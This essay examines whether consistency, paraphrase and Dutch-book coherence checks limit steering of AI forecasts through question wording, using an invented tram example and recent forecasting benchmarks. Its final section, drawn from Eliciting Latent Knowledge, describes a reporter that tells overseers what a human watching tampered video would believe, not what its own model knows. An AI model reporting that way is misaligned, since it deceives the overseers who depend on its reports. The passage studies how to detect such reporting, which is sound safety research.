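# Consistency and paraphrase checks as limits on steering AI forecasts through question wording

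## Forecasting questions, equivalent wordings and how wording can steer an answer

An AI forecaster takes a question about an uncertain event, written in ordinary language, and returns a probability. Most run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies sell their forecasts, traders bet on them, and researchers publish them alongside the judgments of human experts. A question about the same event can be worded in many ways, and the forecaster may not give every wording the same probability, so whoever writes the question may have some influence over the answer.

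Consistency checks test for this weakness. A paraphrase check puts one question in two wordings and compares the probabilities. A negation check tests whether the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it will not sum to one. Other checks use logical links between questions. For example, a tram line cannot be more likely to open by June than by September. There is no agreement on how much a forecaster that passes these checks can still be steered by the person who words the question.

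### From question text to a number

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that runs tournaments for bots, has published the prompt that its in-house bots use for yes-or-no questions. The template has blanks for the question's title, a paragraph of background, the resolution criteria (the rules that decide whether the answer counts as yes or no), a news summary and the date. It then instructs the model to note the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and to finish with a probability between 0 and 100. The asker's words go into the template unchanged, so changing a word in the title changes the model's input even when the event is the same.

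In more elaborate systems, a question's wording can also affect the forecast through the material the system retrieves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a pipeline run by the company Cassi AI that generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves and filters recent material, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final figure. If the search queries follow the phrasing of the question, two phrasings can bring back different articles.

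We can treat all of this as a function f that turns a question q into a probability f(q). The same wording can get slightly different answers on different runs, so f(q) is best defined as the average or median of several answers. Builders already do this. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses, reports that 86% of the winners in the platform's autumn 2025 bot tournament combined multiple forecasts.

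### One event, several wordings

Suppose that the invented city of Eastmere is building a tram line. The transport department and a residents' group opposed to the line both want a forecast of whether it will be running by summer. Suppose also that a forecaster returns these answers:

| Question | Relation to the original | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the Eastmere tram carry its first paying passenger on or before 30 June 2027? | Original | 58% |
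| Will a paying passenger have ridden the Eastmere tram before 1 July 2027? | Paraphrase | 55% |
| Will the long-delayed Eastmere tram finally carry its first paying passenger on or before 30 June 2027? | Paraphrase in loaded language | 46% |
| Will 30 June 2027 end without any paying passenger having ridden the Eastmere tram? | Negation | 47% |
| Will the Eastmere tram carry its first paying passenger on or before 30 September 2027? | Different question | 71% |

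The original question and its two paraphrases are equivalent, meaning that they resolve the same way in every possible outcome. The wording gap is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities a forecaster gives one event across equivalent questions. Here it is 58 − 46 = 12 percentage points. Nobody can try every wording, so a measured gap is a lower bound on the true gap, and testing another paraphrase can widen it but never narrow it.

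The negation is a separate test. An answer of 47% that no paying passenger will ride implies a 53% chance that one will, but the answer to the original question was 58%. The two stated figures sum to 105% when they should sum to 100%, and a bettor could in principle use the discrepancy to make a sure profit. The September question belongs to neither test because it concerns a different event, and its answer should be higher because it allows three more months.

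Rewording a question can accidentally change its meaning. "Will the Eastmere tram open by 30 June 2027?" might resolve Yes after a ribbon-cutting with no passengers, while "Will anyone have bought a ticket?" might resolve Yes on advance sales. Changing a deadline or threshold also creates a new question, even if the sentences look alike. A forecaster who gives two such questions different probabilities may simply be reading them correctly.

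Steering by wording means choosing among equivalent questions, or adding irrelevant text, to get a preferred forecast. The transport department would publish 58%, the residents' group 46%, and each could say truthfully that the figure came from the same forecaster. Neither needs a theory of which words push which way if it can experiment first. In July 2026 the writer Scott Alexander tried a system from the company FutureSearch. It took five minutes and cost $8 to answer one question, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. At that price, fifty wordings cost $400. (Part of what such a search turns up would be run-to-run noise, which is one reason to compare medians.)

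### What a committed forecaster leaves open

A department that owns its forecasting model can adjust the assumed growth in passengers until the tram appears to pay for itself. One remedy is a committed forecaster, meaning one whose operator fixed and published the model and settings before anyone asked the questions. The asker then can't change the assumptions but can still choose the wording, because a general-purpose forecaster has to accept questions that its operator did not foresee.

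Wording is one of several ways to influence a published forecast, and committing to choices in advance limits the others better than it limits wording. The most obvious of these is the choice of model. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt and scored them against each other. The best averaged 11.3 points per question and the twelfth 5.9, and models whose scores differ that much must be returning different probabilities. Naming the model in advance stops an asker from choosing among their answers.

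The evidence supplied can matter even more. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests its baseline models with and without the current prediction-market price in the prompt. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that on market questions they score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where answering 50% every time scores 50. Whoever chooses the background paragraph can therefore strongly influence the forecast. A committed forecaster can prevent this by doing its own research under a published procedure, although its search may depend on the question's wording.

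An asker could also run the forecaster ten times and report the most convenient result. A published rule, such as reporting the median of five runs, removes that choice.

Commitment does not determine which question to ask. Alexander's test question was whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch gave 7% and a rival, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human expert answered 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording, according to Astral Codex Ten. An asker who resolves such an ambiguity in a convenient direction changes the event being forecast, as does one who moves a deadline from June to September. A careful reader can at least see this, because the published question states what the forecast is about. Steering by wording alone is harder to spot because the event is the right one, the question may look fair, and the reader never sees the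 versions the asker discarded.

### Framing in human judgment

People's choices also depend on how the options are described. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave students a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

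In that experiment, the problem stated the probabilities, and the wording changed how willing respondents were to choose a risky option. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) is a closer precedent for forecasting because it concerns judged probability. It proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "An accident" and "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident" cover the same deaths, but the list tends to get the higher probability. Tversky and Koehler call listing the possibilities in this way "unpacking". Unpacking the event in question raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

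The Eastmere department could use this by asking whether a paying passenger will ride by 30 June "on the full line, on a shortened first section, on a trial service or in any other way". Its opponents would list the things that could go wrong. Tversky and Koehler also found that the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite sum to one. A person can therefore pass a negation check and still be swayed by a well-chosen list.

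### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

Question wording matters because, by late 2026, people have reason to trust AI forecasts. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 58% forecast that a tram will open on time scores (0.58 − 1)² = 0.176 if it does, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

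A question's wording alone carries some information about the outcome. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models only the wording of resolved prediction-market questions, without search or background. Four Claude models, since superseded, scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the overall share of Yes outcomes would have scored about 0.216.

Systems that combine search with several models do far better, and they are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Earlier in 2026 superforecasters still led the best language models on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for November. In July, ahead of that projection, the institute reported that several systems were statistically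 indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of the hypothesis that Cassi AI's system was exactly as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also became the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often concern one-off events.

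Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that by October the index stood at 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. The human figures are the weak point. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that they come from a single round in 2024, so improving AI systems are compared with fixed human scores. The institute had listed the same problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

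Dominus found that none of 527 ForecastBench entries demonstrably beat the market price it had been shown, after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters did not demonstrably beat the market price either. A forecaster that relies on a market price probably changes its answer little when the question is reworded, because the price stays the same. But most questions that a ministry or a campaign group would want to steer have no market price to rely on.

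Metaculus avoids an ageing baseline by comparing bots with its Pro forecasters on live questions, and the gap between them has nearly closed. On 1 December, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported head-to-head scores for the best ten bots against ten Pros, where zero means equal performance. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), though Pros still held the first four individual places. In the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, including first, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that as of November AI equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions but was still weaker on conditional ones, such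 as "if this party wins, will the market crash?"

People have begun to use AI forecasts as the forecasts have become more accurate. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) prints probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. One company founder told Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, about turning $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months. Alexander also expects the public to accept a precise figure such as 11% more readily from a machine than from a person, and to suspect the machine less of bias. If that is right, people would also place some of that trust in a forecast that had been steered by the question's wording.

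An accurate forecaster can still have a sizeable wording gap. If a well-calibrated forecaster, one whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, shifted every answer by 6 points (half the Eastmere gap), its expected Brier score would rise by 0.06², or 0.0036. ForecastBench's index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, so a forecaster at the superforecasters' 68.9 would fall to about 68.3. That drop is roughly a tenth of the difference in score between superforecasters and ordinary people. Tournaments also score only one wording of each question, so a gap between wordings would not show up in their rankings.

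## The case that coherence checks leave one answer per event

An asker can steer a forecast through wording only if the forecaster gives the same event different probabilities when the question is phrased differently. On the most optimistic view of consistency checks, a forecaster that passes them all gives each event a single probability, because the probability belongs to the event and the question only identifies the event. On this view, if the forecaster's answers obey the laws of probability, the Eastmere transport department and the residents' group will get the same figure however they phrase their questions.

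### Events and their descriptions

Probability theory starts from a list of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. An event is a set of outcomes. A probability distribution gives each outcome a weight, the weights sum to one, and the probability of an event is the total weight of its outcomes. The Eastmere questions worded "on or before 30 June 2027" and "before 1 July 2027" describe the same event, so every distribution gives them the same probability despite the different wording.

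A set of forecasts is coherent if some probability distribution P satisfies f(q) = P(E(q)) for every question q in the set, where f(q) is the forecast for q and E(q) is the event it asks about. If two questions q and r in a coherent set are equivalent, then E(q) = E(r), so f(q) = f(r) and the wording gap is zero. The asker therefore can't change the forecast by choosing among equivalent wordings in the set.

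This argument depends on what counts as one event, and philosophers' versions of the probability axioms differ on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that in one version, only the truths of propositional logic must have probability one. Other versions extend the rule to all logical truths or to all necessary truths. The equivalence of "on or before 30 June" and "before 1 July" comes from the calendar, not from propositional logic. Under the weakest version, a forecaster could therefore answer 58% to one tram question and 46% to the other without breaking an axiom. The optimistic view needs a stronger version, in which sentences that are true in exactly the same circumstances describe one event. It is reasonable to hold forecasters to this, since a question's resolution criteria spell out which circumstances count as Yes.

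### De Finetti's theorem

The classic argument for coherence supposes that a forecaster must trade at its own probabilities. If it forecasts 58% for an event, anyone may buy from it or sell to it, for 58 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets at these prices that guarantees the forecaster a loss whatever happens. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who is 51% confident in a statement and 51% confident in its negation would pay $1.02 for two bets that together return $1. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, held that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability is inconsistent and exposed to such a book.

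*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states a theorem that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937. For a finite list of events, no Dutch book exists against the stated probabilities if and only if they extend to a probability distribution over the events and all their combinations.

Suppose a forecaster gives probability a to "Will a paying passenger ride by 30 June?" and b to the negated question. If a + b is more than 1, as with 0.58 + 0.47, a trader can sell the forecaster both bets for $1.05 and pay out only $1, because exactly one of them wins. If a + b is less than 1, the trader can buy both for less than $1 and collect $1. The forecaster therefore avoids a Dutch book only if a + b = 1, and then a and 1 − a form a probability distribution over the two outcomes that matches both answers.

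When a + b = 1, no combination of bets guarantees the trader a profit. Suppose the trader stakes s on the event and t on its negation, with negative numbers for bets against. If the passenger rides, the trader's profit is s(1 − a) − tb, which equals (s − t)(1 − a). If nobody rides, it is t(1 − b) − sa, which equals −(s − t)a. These two amounts can't both be positive, whatever s and t are.

The general proof is geometric. The answers (a, b) can be plotted as a point. The two outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent answers lie on the straight line between them. With more questions, the line becomes a many-sided solid with an outcome at each corner. If the forecaster's answers lie outside the solid, a flat surface can separate the answers from the solid, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

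Equivalent questions are a simple case. If the forecaster gives the original tram question 58% and the loaded paraphrase 46%, a trader can buy the bet at 46 cents, sell it at 58 cents and keep 12 cents whatever the outcome. The department and the residents' group exploit the same discrepancy when each publishes the figure it prefers. By the theorem, a forecaster that allows no sure profit must give both wordings the same probability, so the department and the group have only one figure to publish.

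### Ten checks and the steering they rule out

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) breaks the laws of probability into ten checks that a program can run on a forecaster. Each check pairs a logical relation between questions with a condition that the answers must meet. In the table, P, Q and R are questions, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "at least one of".

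| Check | Condition on the answers | What an asker could exploit if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | f(P) = f(Q), where P and Q are equivalent | A choice between wordings |
| Negation | f(P) + f(¬P) = 1 | Asking whether the event will fail to happen |
| Consequence | f(P) ≤ f(Q), where P implies Q | Adding detail that makes an event seem likelier |
| And | max(f(P) + f(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ f(P∧Q) ≤ min(f(P), f(Q)) | Joining two events into one question |
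| Or | max(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ f(P∨Q) ≤ min(1, f(P) + f(Q)) | Offering two events as alternatives |
| AndOr | f(P) + f(Q) = f(P∨Q) + f(P∧Q) | Switching between separate and combined questions |
| But | f(P∨Q) = f(P) + f(¬P∧Q) | Splitting an event into parts and adding them up |
| Cond | f(P) × f(Q given P) = f(P∧Q) | Replacing a joint question with a chain of two steps |
| CondCond | f(P) × f(Q given P) × f(R given P∧Q) = f(P∧Q∧R) | Replacing a joint question with a chain of three steps |
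| ExpEvidence | f(P) = f(P given Q) × f(Q) + f(P given ¬Q) × (1 − f(Q)) | Asking about each scenario separately and averaging |

The paraphrase and negation checks deal with an asker who reports the answer to a single question, and the other checks matter because an asker can also combine the answers to several questions. Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% chance of a first paying passenger by the end of May and a 25% chance of the first one in June. The transport department could add these and publish 65%, although the forecaster gave 58% when asked directly. The But check rules this out. It also covers the unpacking that Tversky and Koehler found in people, when the asker asks about the parts in separate questions. If the asker lists the parts inside one question, that question is a paraphrase of the original, so the paraphrase check applies.

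An asker could also try to steer a forecast with conditional questions. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance that the tram gets its safety certificate by March at 60%, and the chance that it carries a passenger by 30 June at 80% if it gets the certificate and 10% if it does not. The residents' group could calculate 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 52% and publish that. The ExpEvidence check requires the direct answer to equal this average, which is the law of total probability. Equivalently, if the forecast will become either 80% or 10% once the March decision is known, today's forecast must already equal the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each decision. If the forecasts pass this check, an asker therefore gets the same answer by asking directly as by combining forecasts that depend on a future event.

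Any one of these checks is easy to pass. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes Paraphrase, Negation and ExpEvidence. It also passes Consequence, And, Or and AndOr. But it fails the other three, and an asker could exploit those failures. For example, a 50% chance that the tram carries its first passenger by the end of May and a 50% chance that it does so in June add up to a 100% chance that it does so by the end of June. It is much harder to build a forecaster that passes all ten checks on many different questions without something like a consistent picture of the world.

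The checks are reliable only if the questions are related in the way the checks assume. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the related questions, and used another model call to reject sets that lacked the intended relation, such as a supposed negation whose resolution criteria were not the opposite of the original's. The forecaster then answered each question without seeing the others, as it would if someone asked only their preferred wording.

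### The size of a violation

Because of run-to-run noise, almost no forecaster would pass a test of exact equality. Paleka and colleagues instead measure the size of a violation by the profit a trader could make from it. They use a logarithmic market maker, which changes its price as the trader buys or sells, because with fixed prices the trader could repeat the winning bets without limit and even a tiny violation would yield infinite profit. A trader who moves the price of a bet from p₀ to p₁ earns log p₁ − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) if it does not, with natural logarithms. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee.

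For the negation check this has an exact formula. Let a be the answer to a question and b the answer to its negation. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which sum to one as they should. If the event happens, the trader earns log p − log a on the question and log p − log(1 − b) on the negation, for a total of

2 log p − log[a(1 − b)].

If the event does not happen, the total is

2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)b].

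Raising p increases the trader's profit if the event happens and reduces it if the event does not. The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two totals, so it is largest where they are equal, which is where

p / (1 − p) = √[a(1 − b)] / √[(1 − a)b].

Putting this p back into either total gives the arbitrage metric:

V(a, b) = −2 log( √[a(1 − b)] + √[(1 − a)b] ).

When b = 1 − a, the square roots are a and 1 − a, their sum is 1, and the metric V is zero. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are √0.2 = 0.4472 and √0.3 = 0.5477. Their sum is 0.9949, and V is about 0.0102. The trader moves the price of the question from 0.5 to 0.449 and the price of its negation from 0.6 to 0.551. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the question and gains 0.117 on the negation. If it does not, the trader gains 0.096 on the question and loses 0.086 on the negation. The profit is about 0.01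 either way.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the metric reaches 0.01, which corresponds to giving the two main parties a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election. That tolerance leaves an asker some room to steer the answers. The metric falls quickly as discrepancies get smaller, so answers of 0.5 and 0.51, which should total one, score only 0.0001. The same discrepancy scores higher near certainty. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 are ten points off a total of one, as are 0.5 and 0.6, but they score 0.057, more than five times as high. The higher score makes sense because the second answer implies odds of 99 to 1 on an event that the first puts at about 8 to 1.

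For a paraphrase check, the answer to the second wording replaces 1 − b. Eastmere's rival askers obtained 58% and 46%, which give a metric of 0.0145 and fail the check. The method works for any number of wordings, and the trader then settles on a price that is the average of the answers in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For the three Eastmere wordings, at 58%, 55% and 46%, that price is 53%.

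### Testing all the answers together

A forecaster can pass a check on every pair of its answers and still be incoherent overall. For example, it might give 40% to a first paying passenger by June, 40% to one between July and December, and 40% to one later or never. Any two of these answers are compatible, since two exclusive events can each have a 40% chance. But all three sum to 120%, so a trader who sells the forecaster a $1 bet on each outcome at those odds makes 20 cents for certain.

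Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoid the problem by searching for the best Dutch book against all the answers at once. They first divide the possibilities into the finest outcomes that the questions can tell apart. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not, let pᵢ be the forecaster's answer on event i, and let bᵢ be the trader's stake on it, negative for a bet against. A stake of bᵢ costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens, so the trader's total profit in outcome j is the sum over all events of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). The arbitrage profit is

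the maximum over stakes b, of the minimum over outcomes j, of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Limiting the total stakes keeps the result finite, so it measures guaranteed profit per unit staked. A computer can calculate it exactly by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints use only weighted sums of the variables.

Their worked example comes from stock returns. The model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities for the next day's return z, measured in standard deviations. It put the chance of a return between −1 and 0 at 0.4000, the chance of one between 0 and 1 at 0.3833, and the chance of one between −1 and 1 at 0.8167. The two parts sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the whole. The trader therefore buys the parts and sells the whole. With bets that each pay $100, the results are:

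| Next day's return | Bet on −1 to 0, bought for $40.00 | Bet on 0 to 1, bought for $38.33 | Bet on −1 to 1, sold for $81.67 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ z < 0 | +$60.00 | −$38.33 | −$18.33 | +$3.34 |
| 0 ≤ z < 1 | −$40.00 | +$61.67 | −$18.33 | +$3.34 |
| Any other | −$40.00 | −$38.33 | +$81.67 | +$3.34 |

The stakes total $300, so the profit per unit staked is 3.34/300 = 0.0111.

The same number also measures how far the forecasts are from coherence. To repair the example, we can raise each part by 0.0111 and lower the whole by 0.0111, giving 0.4111 + 0.3944 = 0.8056 after rounding. Every repair must change at least one answer by at least that much. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the largest profit a trader can guarantee always equals this distance from coherence. A trader's lowest profit over single outcomes is also the lowest average profit over probability distributions on those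 outcomes, because an average can't be lower than the lowest profit in it. The minimax theorem then lets us swap the order of the choices, so that the distribution is chosen first and the trader responds. The trader does best by putting the whole stake on the answer that differs most from the distribution, and earns exactly that difference on average. The distribution that minimizes the trader's profit is therefore the one whose largest difference from the forecasts is smallest.

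Paraphrases need no special treatment in this program, which represents them as two events with identical rows of ones and zeros. A trader who stakes half a unit on the wording of the tram question that got 46% and half a unit against the wording that got 58% is guaranteed a profit of 0.06. If the arbitrage profit is zero, every pair of equivalent questions in the set must have the same answer.

### What a pass proves

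In the August 2026 version of *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews argues from the "if and only if" in de Finetti's theorem that a test based on the theorem covers everything coherence requires of the answers collected. If the arbitrage profit is zero, some probability distribution matches every answer. Any further consistency check on the same answers would test a property that all probability distributions share, so the forecaster would necessarily pass it. Passing a list of selected checks does not guarantee passing the others, as the three 40% forecasts show.

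The guarantee covers only the answers collected. A forecaster that is coherent across fifty wordings may still give a different answer to the fifty-first. Andrews and Sarkar note that adding events to the set can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. The optimistic view therefore depends on the tester finding the wordings that an asker would find. Andrews proposes writing each problem formally, then describing it in several ways, so that disagreements between descriptions count as violations. He also suggests having a second model invent new problems based on the forecaster's earlier failures. A tester who did this would search for exploitable questions much as an interested asker would, but to remove them.

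He adds one restriction, that the model must have a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions. It isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. The restriction changes little for a committed forecaster, because the published settings already fix the role.

A tester can calculate a Dutch book's profit before the event resolves, because the book profits in every outcome. Andrews and Sarkar demonstrated this by asking about single-day stock returns two, five and ten years after dates in late 2025. They found average arbitrage profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, respectively, although nobody can score the forecasts for accuracy until those days arrive. Paleka and colleagues likewise built 3,000 checks from questions about events up to 2028. Early testing is perhaps the main practical attraction of coherence checks for someone worried about steering.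 The Eastmere forecast influences a decision long before June 2027, and a reader could ask for the coherence results on the day of publication.

### A predictor with a single target

Coherence only requires a forecaster's answers to match some probability distribution, so a coherent forecaster may still be slanted. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his organisation LawZero are developing Scientist AI, a design for an AI that predicts without pursuing goals of its own, which would train a forecaster towards one particular distribution. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

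Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the correct answer before training starts. They begin with a prior, a probability distribution over ways the world might work that favours simpler explanations. They condition it on a fixed dataset to get a posterior, the distribution a perfect reasoner would hold after seeing the data. They require a training objective that is zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. Two equivalent statements are true in the same possible worlds, so a posterior that accounts for the equivalence gives them the same probability. A Predictor that answered 58% to one and 46% to the other would be wrong about at least one, and training would push it towards the common value.

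The design also changes how the system treats an asker's opinions. It records most text in the training data as a fact about who wrote what, separately from whether the content is true. LawZero argues that adding "I believe" to a statement would therefore not make the Predictor more likely to agree, though it can have that effect on an assistant trained to please its users. If the residents' group mentioned its doubts about the tram, the Predictor would treat the remark as something a residents' group had said. This argument rests on the design, and no experiment yet supports it. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for sorting the text but no finished algorithm.

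Their treatment of wording is more cautious than the argument from a single target might suggest. Formally, each string of words names its own true-or-false variable, so two paraphrases are two variables, and the definitions don't require them to agree. The posterior is guaranteed to give them the same probability only if the prior and the data together rule out worlds in which one is true and the other false.

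Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn such agreements from evidence. A single fact can explain paraphrases, translations, measurements and many people's reports, while a system that gave each phrasing its own meaning would need a longer explanation of the same data. They also expect the training objective to penalise answers that conflict across paraphrases. Where a statement is ambiguous, they want the Predictor to spread its probability over the possible readings instead of confidently choosing a wrong one.

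They present these as assumptions for engineers to test, partly by checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They also concede that in practice the Predictor will never represent an exactly consistent probability distribution. Even a forecaster whose target is one correct answer per event would therefore need paraphrase checks to show how close it came to that target.

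## The case that a coherent forecaster can still be slanted

A forecaster that passes every consistency check gives the Eastmere transport department and the residents' group the same figure, however they word the question. That figure can still be slanted, meaning higher or lower than the evidence supports, and so favour one of them. Coherence doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the forecaster's answers to be consistent with one another, and many different sets of answers meet that requirement.

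### Two forecasters that pass every check

Suppose two forecasters consider whether the Eastmere tram will carry a paying passenger by 30 June (P) and whether it will get its safety certificate by March (Q). Each answers every question from its own probability distribution over the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Pessimistic forecaster | Optimistic forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate and passenger | 0.25 | 0.68 |
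| Certificate, no passenger | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Passenger, no certificate | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The pessimistic forecaster gives the tram a 30% chance of carrying a passenger by 30 June, and the optimistic one gives it 70%. Both pass all ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use. One check needs a third event, R, which here is rain in Eastmere on 1 July. Both forecasters give R a 40% chance whatever happens to the tram.

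| Check | Pessimistic forecaster | Optimistic forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.70 = 0.70 |
| Negation | 0.30 + 0.70 = 1 | 0.70 + 0.30 = 1 |
| Consequence (P∧Q implies P) | 0.25 ≤ 0.30 | 0.68 ≤ 0.70 |
| And | 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.30 | 0.50 ≤ 0.68 ≤ 0.70 |
| Or | 0.50 ≤ 0.55 ≤ 0.80 | 0.80 ≤ 0.82 ≤ 1 |
| AndOr | 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.55 + 0.25 | 0.70 + 0.80 = 0.82 + 0.68 |
| But | 0.55 = 0.30 + 0.25 | 0.82 = 0.70 + 0.12 |
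| Cond (Q, then P given Q) | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 |
| CondCond (Q, then P, then R) | 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.272 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.70 |

No trader can make a sure profit from either forecaster alone. A trader could buy the bet from the pessimist at 30 cents and sell it to the optimist at 70, but that profit would show only that the two disagree, not which of them is slanted.

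Anyone who can edit a coherent forecaster can slant it without making it incoherent. They could double the weight of every outcome in which the tram opens on time, then divide all the weights by their new total. A 58% forecast of an on-time opening becomes 1.16 / (1.16 + 0.42), or 73%, and the answers to all the linked questions change consistently with it.

This does make a slant harder to hide. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a certificate at 60% and the chance that the tram carries a passenger without one at 10%. Its forecast for the tram can then be anything from 4%, if it thinks the tram would never carry a passenger even with a certificate, to 64%, if it thinks a certificate would make a passenger certain. To reach 70%, the forecaster would have to raise one of the other two answers. If it raised the certificate to 80%, the decision in March would give critics some early evidence.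 But it can still slant its forecast within the range of 4% to 64% without changing either answer.

A forecaster can also be coherent without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question passes only some of the ten checks, but a forecaster who is certain of a single imagined future passes them all. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster answers every question with 0 or 1, and the answers are consistent because they all describe the same possible future. Andrews and Sarkar also note that a model that had memorised the real stock returns would show no incoherence. A perfect score therefore cannot distinguish knowledge of the outcome from unfounded certainty.

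Andrews, whose argument from de Finetti's theorem supports the optimistic view, accepts that a coherent forecaster can still be slanted. He writes that coherence leaves the underlying probabilities arbitrary, and that a model can be coherent but poorly calibrated, or well calibrated on many events but incoherent. Similarly, he says a model that passes tests of both its beliefs and its aims behaves as if it had definite beliefs and goals, but "both could be terrible". He therefore recommends using coherence penalties alongside other evaluations and training signals.

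### Consistency and honesty

A forecaster could also give consistent answers that differ from what its own internal model implies. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered whether consistency checks could prevent this. In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system has a predictor, which predicts what the vault's camera will show, and a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" A robber could tamper with the camera so that the video shows a diamond that is no longer there.

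Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be a "direct translator", which reads the answer from the predictor's model of events. They worry that training will instead produce a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both give correct answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training on those cases can't distinguish between them.

One proposed remedy is to penalise inconsistencies across many different situations, because a human simulator deals with each situation separately and its answers may not fit together. For example, suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond. The vault stops the theft 1% of the time, and tampering hides it another 1% of the time. After a certain innocent-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%, but a person who doesn't understand the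 trick still puts it at 1%.

After that action, the video shows a safe diamond about half the time. A person would think a real rescue and tampering equally likely explanations, so the human simulator divides its probability evenly between them. Across many runs, it gives each a 25% chance but gives both together only 0.5%, compared with about 6% if they were independent. The direct translator gives tampering 49%, a real rescue 1%, and both together about 0.5%, as independence requires. An overseer who penalised the strange correlation would therefore favour the direct translator.

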